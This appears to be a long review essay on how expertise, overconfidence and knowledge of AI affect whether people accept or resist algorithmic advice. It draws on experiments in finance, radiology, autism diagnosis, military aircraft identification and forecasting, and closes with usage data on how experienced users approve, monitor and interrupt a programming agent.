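When the algorithm always gave advice, the people who rated their financial skills highest accepted about half as much of it as the others did, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of people's first answers. When the algorithm sometimes abstained, these self-rated experts accepted more of its advice. The others accepted slightly less, but that drop could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

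Not all of the rejected advice would have helped. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them, so a participant who had already chosen the other lost nothing by keeping it. The clearest errors came when participants gave a bad first answer and then rejected the advice. After a bad first answer, self-rated experts who received constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early in the session and 41% later on. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 decisions, and since the AI never gave bad advice, they can't show whether self-rated experts would have been better at rejecting it.

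*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) tested whether feeling like an expert changes how people respond to an AI. Participants played film executives who had to decide, from a poster and an AI's recommendation, whether to produce a film. Beforehand, they were randomly assigned to read tips that either helped them pass a test about film-making or were useless for it. Those with the useful tips came to see themselves as experts. A survey of self-rated skill couldn't isolate the effect of this feeling, because people who feel expert differ in other ways. When the AI's recommendations changed format after the practice round, for example from words to percentages, the people who felt inexpert accepted more of them. The self-perceived experts were less susceptible to the change. Confidence can therefore alter how people respond to an AI even when their skill is the same, though the effect here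 depended on an unfamiliar format.

### Why experts hold back

Overconfidence is the cause with the strongest experimental support. An expert with an error spread of 8 who believes it is 4 will give the bank's program a weight of 0.14 instead of 0.39. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1996 study by Whitecotton in which professional financial analysts who were more confident beforehand relied less on an aid for forecasting earnings.

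Sieck and Arkes tested whether reducing overconfidence would make people use an aid more. In their third experiment, 75 psychology students judged from five facts whether prospective jurors supported physician-assisted suicide. In the second half of the task, they could click to see the prediction of a statistical equation that was right about 77% of the time. Before that, some students had to compare their average confidence with their accuracy and answer questions about the difference.

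| | No feedback on confidence | Feedback on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation's verdict | 48% | 68% |
| Agreed with the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct judgements | 64% | 68% |

When students without this feedback went against the equation, they thought they had been right 61% of the time, but they had been right about 25% of the time. Reducing this overconfidence took more than telling students the right answer after each case, which had not worked in the first experiment.

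The experiment shows that overconfidence can make people neglect an aid that performs better than they do. But the participants were psychology students, who lack the reputations and clients that professionals have, so overconfidence may not be the main reason professionals neglect such aids.

Experts are not overconfident in every field. Sieck and Arkes mention a study of bridge in which expert players judged their chances of winning a hand very accurately, while less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players find out within minutes whether they were right, and do so thousands of times. According to Larrick and Feiler, expertise develops only where the task is predictable and experience gives quick, accurate feedback. Quiz players also get such feedback, but a security analyst may wait years for it. I therefore expect unjustified discounting of algorithmic advice to be worst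 where outcomes arrive slowly.

Experts can reasonably discount an algorithm's advice when they have information it lacks. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, defend the rule that statistical formulas predict at least as well as human experts, but the rule applies only when both use the same evidence. In the baseball and tutoring experiments, experts and novices saw the same material, so the experts had little chance to use private information. Such experiments are good for detecting unjustified discounting, but they can't show how common it is in jobs where experts have information that the algorithm lacks.

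Extra information can also mislead. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict basketball games from each team's record and the half-time score. Half of the participants also learned the teams' names, which made them more confident and less accurate. Similarly, a loan officer who has met an applicant may have learned something important, or may only think she has.

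Professionals may also give algorithmic advice less weight because they are responsible for the outcome. Sieck and Arkes suggest that auditors may regard rating bonds as their duty and see reliance on an equation as neglecting it. In a 1991 study that they cite, only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used a simple formula for rating bonds. A loan officer who must justify her losses may prefer a decision she can explain, even if it is slightly less accurate. But responsibility can also lead people to follow an algorithm, because they can defend a decision by saying that the program approved it. Responsibility also can't be the whole explanation, since the security professionals were answering a survey in which only a prize draw was at stake.

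Algorithms can also threaten experts' professional standing. A formula predicted auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did, and Bishop and Trout quote a description of the wine trade's reaction as "somewhere between violent and hysterical". But people who are hostile to an algorithm may still use its advice. In Hood's experiments, experienced professionals counted features in images and texts with an AI's help. They disliked the AI less and were more accurate when they could choose how detailed its output was, whichever level they chose. They may have wanted some control over the tool more than they wanted to protect their status.

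Experts may accept less advice because they grow tired of checking it. Someone with a firm opinion has to compare it with the AI's every time, while someone without one can just accept the answer. In the experiment on financial decisions, self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6), while the others reported no change. But the researchers attribute only about 2 percentage points of acceptance to the lighter burden, and abstention raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 15 points, so most of the increase still needs another explanation.

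These causes would call for different remedies. Feedback on accuracy should help an overconfident expert but would do little for one who fears blame, and an expert with good private information needs no correction.

### If AI forecasts as well as professionals

The weight experts should give algorithmic advice changes as algorithms improve. It would change, for example, if the combined forecast of ten AI bots became as accurate as that of ten professionals.

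The professional team should then give the bots' combined forecast a weight of 0.5, however much the team's errors overlap with the bots'. A single professional should give it more, because one forecaster is usually less accurate than ten together. If the ten professionals' errors were unrelated to each other and to the bots', one professional's average squared error would be ten times the team's, and her best weight on the bots would be 10/11, or 0.91. Forecasters read much of the same news, so a team's advantage is smaller than this and the right weight is probably lower, but it should still be above 0.5.

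Weights under 0.3, like those of the security professionals, would be very hard to justify for bots that good. A professional who gave the bots little weight after testing them when they were still weak would have been right at the time, but that judgment would now be badly out of date.

A professional's forecast can still be useful when an AI is equally accurate, because averaging the two can reduce error. If their errors are uncorrelated, averaging reduces the spread of errors by 29%, compared with only 5% if the correlation is 0.8. A professional who reads the same reports as the AI and reasons in the same way therefore adds little.

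## Does professional experience protect against wrong AI advice?

An expert who gives an algorithm little weight should at least be hard to mislead. Medicine is a good field for testing this, because researchers can record how long doctors have practised and often know the right answer. In most experiments, beginners follow wrong advice more readily than specialists do. The results differ on how much protection experience gives, and in the largest experiment, years of practice hardly predicted who benefited from AI.

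### Mammograms with planted errors

Later researchers often start from an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

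Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the average experience of each group.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
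| Difference (points) | 59.9 | 56.5 | 36.8 |

All three groups did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch says he was surprised that even highly experienced radiologists were affected. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced group still did 26 points better than the inexperienced one. Judging by the spread among radiologists, the true gap probably lies between 13 and 39 points. The 5-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups could easily be due to chance.

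The differences in the table do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody measured how accurately these radiologists read mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced group's accuracy without suggestions was 50%, correct suggestions raised it by 30 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. If it was 75%, correct suggestions raised it by only 5 points and wrong ones lowered it by 55.

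The comparison between groups also can't show whether the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better or were just better at reading mammograms. Another measure suggests that resistance played some part. Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly a suggested category that was too high biased each radiologist's rating. The average score was 4.0 in the inexperienced group, 2.4 in the moderately experienced group and 1.2 in the very experienced group.

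It was reasonable for a beginner to follow the system. The inexperienced radiologists typically rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. Someone who copied all of the last 40 suggestions would have got 28 right, or 70%. If the averages in the table apply to those 40 mammograms, only the very experienced group did as well as that, with about 71% right, compared with about 64% for the moderately experienced group and 62% for the inexperienced group.

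Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the system was simulated, no patient depended on the readings, and the 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. It is hard to say which way these features biased the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so a system that rarely fails might mislead them more when it does. But readers may also take more care when a patient's treatment depends on their reading.

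The effect may not be specific to AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

### Experiments that include unaided readings

Two experiments from 2025 did measure performance without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read the same 20 scans twice, once with a commercial AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the system had marked something harmless as an aneurysm. Three radiologists at each level of experience each judged these ten false alarms, giving 30 judgements per group.

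| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms rated "certainly not present", without AI | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The same, with AI | 7 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Follow-up MRI recommended for a false alarm, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| The same, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Real aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

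The false alarms strongly affected the inexperienced radiologists and had no overall effect on the very experienced ones. But the inexperienced radiologists also gained most from correct advice. The three of them each read scans containing 12 aneurysms, so they could make 36 detections in total. They made about 25 without AI and all 36 with it, but the AI also led to 12 more MRI scans for harmless features. The tradeoff would be worse in ordinary practice, where only about 2% of people have an aneurysm and false alarms can easily outnumber real findings.

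A result from three specialists cannot show that specialists in general are immune. If a quarter of all such specialists were easily swayed, a random group of three would include no easily swayed members 42% of the time (0.75³). The experiment also cannot separate experience from age, since the inexperienced radiologists were all aged 26 to 30 and the very experienced ones were all over 35.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey in which 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three sets of X-rays of the arm or hand. They answered first without help, then with a map of the areas the AI had focused on, and finally with the AI's verdict. The AI had done well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 sets used in the study.

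When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7. Because the radiographers lost less from wrong advice without gaining less from right advice, these figures suggest they were better at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to follow the AI.

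However, the figures depend on very few decisions. After seeing a wrong verdict, the students made 53 decisions and the qualified radiographers 39, so the losses amount to about five decisions for the students and two for the radiographers. The published averages weight each set of X-rays equally, but weighting each decision equally gives losses of 6.4 and 4.1 points, respectively. Even the qualified radiographers were right only 57% of the time before seeing any AI output, perhaps partly because many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

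In all three experiments, wrong advice affected the least experienced people most. This agreement across different kinds of image suggests that experience offers some protection, but the samples are too small to show whether ten years of practice halves the risk of being misled or nearly removes it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) extends the evidence beyond images. Clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one.

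### Experts who reject right advice

Experience can also make doctors harder to help with AI advice. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who assessed videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Four were experts, but the other 18 also had an average of ten years in practice. The published counts of decisions before and after AI advice allow a comparison within each group.

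| | Non-experts (18) | Experts (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before AI advice | 68% | 71% |
| Right after AI advice | 75% | 74% |
| First wrong, then followed right advice | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| First right, then followed wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| First right, then changed to wrong although the AI was right | 6 of 457 (1.3%) | 5 of 183 (2.7%) |

Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one despite right advice (p = 0.042). That p-value matches a comparison limited to decisions that doctors changed when the AI was right. Of these changes, 5 of the experts' 21 and 6 of the non-experts' 76 were for the worse. Among all the cases where a doctor and the AI were both right at first, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also call these changes algorithm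 aversion, which is odd because the AI had agreed with the doctor's first answer.

The experts' more serious error was to keep a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, which they did in 41 of 57 cases. They were more reluctant than the non-experts to follow the AI but no better at resisting wrong advice, so their reluctance did not help them. This pattern is tentative because there were only four experts. But the AI was right in 85% of cases, and both groups would have done better by copying it. In interviews, doctors often could not say why they had disregarded the AI's advice, except that it "did not feel right".

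Senior doctors do accept correct advice in some settings. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency doctors in Turkey, some of whom were specialists. Doctors at first overlooked a small collapsed lung in 339 cases, and they ordered a CT scan in 62% of these after the AI marked it. Doctors at every level of seniority ordered more scans after seeing the AI's output. Ordering a scan may be easier than reversing a diagnosis, since a doctor can take the advice seriously without admitting a mistake. The AI was always right in this experiment, so the results cannot show who would have resisted a false alarm.

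### An experiment with 140 radiologists

The largest experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), did not plant errors in the AI's advice. In it, the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also ignored the correlation between its predictions and their own information when weighing the two.

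In a separate analysis of the experiment, researchers looked for the radiologists who gained most from AI. The analysis covered 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 findings on chest X-rays, such as pneumonia and fractures. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value. Depending on the radiologist, AI reduced the average error by up to 1.4 points or increased it by up to 1.3. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

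Years of experience, chest specialization and previous use of AI tools did not clearly predict radiologists' overall gain. For experience, the analysts compared radiologists who had up to six years with those who had more. When they combined all three characteristics, the radiologists they expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the rest by 0.09.

More surprisingly, the radiologists' accuracy without AI did not clearly predict their gain either. Regression to the mean can easily create a false link between the two. A radiologist who has bad luck with some X-rays will probably do better on them the next time, with or without AI. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure her skill and her gain, she will look like a weak reader who improved because of the AI. When the analysts deliberately used the same X-rays for both, each extra point of error without AI went with about 0.36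 points of extra gain. They found no clear link when they measured skill and gain on different patients.

These findings are compatible with those of the small experiments, because Dratsch and colleagues tested who is misled by wrong advice, whereas the analysis of 140 radiologists tested who gains overall. Doctors who rely less on AI lose less from its wrong advice but also gain less from its right advice, and the two effects can cancel out. This seems to have happened among the German dermatologists. Küper and colleagues found that those with more experience followed less of both the right and the wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 points among those with more, a difference that could be due to chance.

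The studies also compared different ranges of experience. The inexperienced group in the mammography experiment had read mammograms for five months, and the inexperienced radiologists in the aneurysm experiment had worked in neuroradiology for at most a year. If most of the protection develops in the first few years, comparing doctors with more and less than five or six years of experience will largely miss it.

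### What rare errors cost

Planted errors also make the difference between beginners and specialists look more important than it would be with a reliable system. Let a be a reader's accuracy when the advice is right, b her accuracy when it is wrong, and e the share of advice that is wrong. Her overall accuracy with AI is then

a − e(a − b)

The second term is the loss caused by the AI's errors, compared with an AI that is always right. The table applies the formula to the mammography results.

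| Share of advice that is wrong | Cost per 100 cases, inexperienced | Cost per 100 cases, very experienced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 18.0 | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, its mistakes reduce the number of correct readings per 100 by about 3.0 in the inexperienced group and about 1.8 in the very experienced group. Right advice has to raise accuracy by more than these amounts for the AI to be worth using, assuming that readers working alone would do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. An inexperienced radiologist who would get 70% right alone would reach 76.7% with the AI, but one who would get 78% right alone would do slightly worse with it.

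The calculation assumes that readers follow rare errors as readily as frequent ones, which nobody has tested here. But it helps explain why experience can matter a great deal in an experiment with planted errors yet hardly affect an overall average. In the experiment with 140 radiologists, the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference value in 176,130 judgements, and AI reduced the average error in these by 0.7 points. The AI's probability was more than 80 points off in only 371 judgements, and AI increased the average error in these by 17 points.

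Evidence from real screening suggests that the benefits of AI support can outweigh the harm from its mistakes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. These results include any harm from the AI's mistakes. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

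However, an average over all cases is a poor measure of a safeguard. If a hospital employs radiologists partly to catch the AI's mistakes, it should look at the five cases in 100 where the AI is wrong. Based on the figures from the mammography experiment, an inexperienced radiologist would get one of the five right and a very experienced one would get two or three. Experience more than doubles the number of errors caught, but even very experienced radiologists miss over half.

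### Missed findings and first opinions

Most of these experiments tested advice that was visibly wrong, such as a mark on a healthy artery. A finding the AI misses may be more dangerous, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment by a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. Ten professional readers from British breast screening read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system.

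The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. But they did better with AI on healthy cases with false alarms, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. The system's low suspicion scores may have reassured them. In one healthy case, it gave its marks scores of only 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly reported a problem fell from six to two.

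The sample was small and contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, but the study suggests that professionals who resist an AI's false alarms, as the specialists in the aneurysm experiment did, can still be misled when the AI misses a finding.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output may protect beginners too. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied ten trainee radiologists with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging. The trainees rated mammograms alone and, four weeks later, reviewed their ratings alongside the output of a commercial AI. They changed only 9.7% of their ratings. The share they recognised of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

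These trainees had about as little experience as the less experienced groups in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, yet they seem to have been much harder to sway. Seeing their own earlier ratings may have helped. But the two studies used different systems, and the 9.7% includes cases where the AI gave the trainees no reason to change their minds. The trainees' study also had no group that reviewed its ratings without AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the review itself.

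Doctors can read an image correctly and still follow wrong AI advice when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees who saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up whatever the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. More skill at reading scans would not solve that problem, because these doctors would already suspect that the AI was wrong.

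## Does knowing about AI change how people use its advice?

Expertise in a task is different from knowledge of AI. A radiologist may read mammograms well without knowing how an AI system goes wrong, while the engineer who built the system may know its weaknesses but be unable to read a mammogram. The two kinds of knowledge can have opposite effects on whether people take advice, since people who are good at a task need advice less, while people who know a little about AI may be readier to take it.

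### A curve in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment that measured both knowledge of AI and use of its advice among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

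The researchers also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. The score combined a two-question quiz, how much people had heard about AI, and their experience of programming and AI applications. The quiz was hard, and only 25 people got full marks.

People who were better at the task changed their answers less. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. AI background showed a different pattern:

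| Switched after AI advice | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz on AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, beginners rely on it too much, and people who know the most rely on it about as much as they should.

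The fall is less certain than the table suggests. The percentages come from a fitted equation, and the 16% for the combined score matches a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary data, the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. It puts the peak at about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. For most people, then, more AI background went with more switching. (The raw averages peak earlier, at around 0.2, so it is unclear where the curve turns.)

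Switching rates don't separate good switches from bad ones, so the evidence on judgement comes from an appendix chart. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. If half of someone's first answers were right, switching at random would give a share of about 50%, so people who knew more about AI may have been better at choosing when to switch. But few people had high AI background scores, and people who make more mistakes at first will also make more good switches by luck.

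Age made almost no difference to how often participants switched after AI advice. Participants were 18 to 93 years old, and in the adjusted model a 50-year age gap changed the switching rate by less than 2.5 percentage points.

### Cadets and civilians of the same age

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people aged 25 or under in the earlier survey who had attended university.

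| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice from an AI or analyst | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets and the public stated almost equal trust in AI, but the cadets followed its wrong advice less than half as often. The last two rows show percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. In the rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers estimate that 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's followed it, after adjusting for other differences.

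Kahn and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion, drawn from the last row, that the cadets were just as reluctant as the public to accept right advice. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice. If half of the advice was right, they received right advice in 258 rounds, and the researchers count 229 rejections. But even if the cadets had guessed, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 129 of those 258 rounds. Many of the "rejections" must be rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The row therefore can't show which group missed useful advice more often.

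This makes it harder to tell whether the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad or only more stubborn. They switched about 40% less often than the public overall and followed wrong advice 57% less often, which suggests they were somewhat better at telling the two apart. The comparison is rough because the overall figure includes human advice and harder rounds.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when they read that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help the cadets here because the advisers described as well tested were no more likely to be right.

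Young people can use AI carefully. The cadets were more excited about AI than civilians of their age, but more doubtful of its accuracy. Among the civilians, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets they were outnumbered by 7 points.

### Training, selection or familiarity?

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the difference, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove this.

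Familiarity with AI is a weak explanation. Once the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' odds of doing so were still 61% lower than the public's after adjustment for background, trust, practice score, age and sex. Their average background score also sits almost exactly at the peak of the earlier curve, where people should switch most, yet they switched less than the public. (The researchers had changed how they calculated the score, so the match is approximate.)

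Skill at the task seems more likely to matter. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%, and people who can't identify an aircraft are unlikely to notice when an AI misidentifies it. In the adjusted analysis, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, but five rounds give a noisy measure of skill. The cadets may also have tried harder, since their course director had invited them and offered bonus points for taking part.

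Selection could also contribute to the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point chooses its students, and 45% of the cadets the director invited completed the survey. The cadets were mostly men at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and were mostly women. The civilians answered in 2022, whereas the cadets answered more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

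*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested training with 116 French pupils, typically aged 13 to 15. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, and the other 40 did not. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of the suggestions left out important information.

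| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good suggestion | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted a poor suggestion | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a poor suggestion | 59% | 28% |

The workshop did not clearly widen the gap between pupils' acceptance of good and poor suggestions, so it may have made them warier of suggestions in general. But it did make them better at telling which of the chatbot's answers were correct. Pupils' ratings of their familiarity with AI and trust in it did not reliably predict what they did.

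The school assigned whole classes rather than individual pupils, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Two days is also a short time. Still, the results make it plausible that training explains part of the cadets' advantage.

### What people expect and what they require

Familiarity with AI seems to raise stated trust. In *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked 327 people to forecast the S&P 500, an American share index, one month ahead. Participants could revise their forecasts after seeing one presented as an algorithm's, which was actually the average forecast of six human experts. They then rated their trust in algorithms and their familiarity with algorithms and with stock forecasting.

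Familiarity with algorithms predicted trust (standardised coefficient 0.24), but familiarity with the task did not (0.02). The link between familiarity with algorithms and trust was stronger among people who had read that the algorithm beat professional advisers about 80% of the time. Familiarity with algorithms had no clear direct effect on the weight of advice. Through its effect on trust, a one standard deviation increase in familiarity moved people only about 3 percentage points further towards the forecast.

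Few of these participants were experts. As in the chatbot experiments, their trust ratings may partly reflect what they had just done. With one forecast each, they also could not show whether they could tell good advice from bad. Higher trust may not be an improvement, because people who trusted the chatbot more also followed more of its wrong answers.

Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021), in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, split reliance on an algorithm into how well a person expects it to perform and how high that expectation must be before she relies on it. One loan officer may ignore the bank's program because she expects it to be wrong. Another may expect it to do well but still ignore it because she demands more certainty from a program than from a colleague. Evidence that the program is accurate could persuade the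 first officer but not the second.

In their experiment, 103 people played four investment games of 24 rounds each. A human managed the fund in two games and an algorithm in the other two, with almost identical returns. In every round, participants predicted the fund's return and then decided whether to invest. The researchers used these answers to calculate each person's threshold, the predicted return at which they were equally likely to invest or stay out. Someone with a threshold of 0.5% for a human and 1% for an algorithm needs to expect a higher return to invest with the algorithm.

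On average, people favoured neither kind of manager: 45 invested more often with the humans, 46 with the algorithms and 12 equally often with both. Differences in predictions and in thresholds were uncorrelated (r = 0.002), so people who expect little of algorithms are not especially likely to set a high threshold for them. Together, the two differences accounted for about two thirds of the variation in people's preference for one kind of manager. That share is less informative than the lack of correlation, because the researchers calculated both the thresholds and the preferences from the same investment decisions.

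Age, education and use of smartphone apps did not clearly predict who favoured algorithms, but the order of the games did. People who played with an algorithm first invested with algorithms 7 percentage points more often than with humans, while those who played with a human first invested with algorithms 3 points less often. The order mainly affected their thresholds.

These two parts might also explain why AI knowledge has no simple effect on reliance. Familiarity could lower people's thresholds, while learning how AI fails could lower their expectations. If familiarity usually comes first, reliance would rise and then fall, as Horowitz and Kahn propose, but neither experiment tested this.

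### Experienced users of AI agents

People who supervise an AI agent choose how closely to watch it as well as whether to accept its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, make these choices. The agent normally asked permission before each action, but users could approve all actions automatically. They could also interrupt it during a turn, which is the work that follows an instruction.

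| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Experienced users more often let an agent run without approving each step, and they also interrupt it more often. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one before the agent takes it, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting is her main way to stop it. Anthropic therefore thinks that experienced users move from approving single actions to monitoring the work as a whole.

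The company mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. Programmers can also test an agent's work by running it, so the pattern may not hold in fields where checking is harder.

The most experienced users may also have been unusually keen from the start, and so more inclined to trust the agent. The figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If these users' turns contained 1.8 times as many actions as newcomers' turns, they interrupted no more often per action.

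Usage logs can't show whether anyone caught more errors, because they record interruptions but not how many mistakes the agent made. A turn with a missed mistake may look the same as a turn with none. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone.

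Planted errors, like those in the mammography experiment, avoid this problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Experienced users who stop approving each action may therefore be giving up a weak safeguard. However, the company published the test to justify replacing these requests with automated checks. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

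Task expertise seems to make people delegate more to agents, although experts often take less advice in experiments. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and separates knowledge of the task from a background in software. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce. The agent took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert and 5 for each instruction from a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

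Some of the link between expertise and success may come from the method, because an AI model judged both from the same transcripts and counted correcting the agent as a sign of expertise. The evidence of success was also limited to what appeared in the session, such as the software passing its tests. An accountant's program can pass every test and still apply the wrong rule to a case the tests don't cover.

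## Who overrides algorithms in real organisations, and are they right to?

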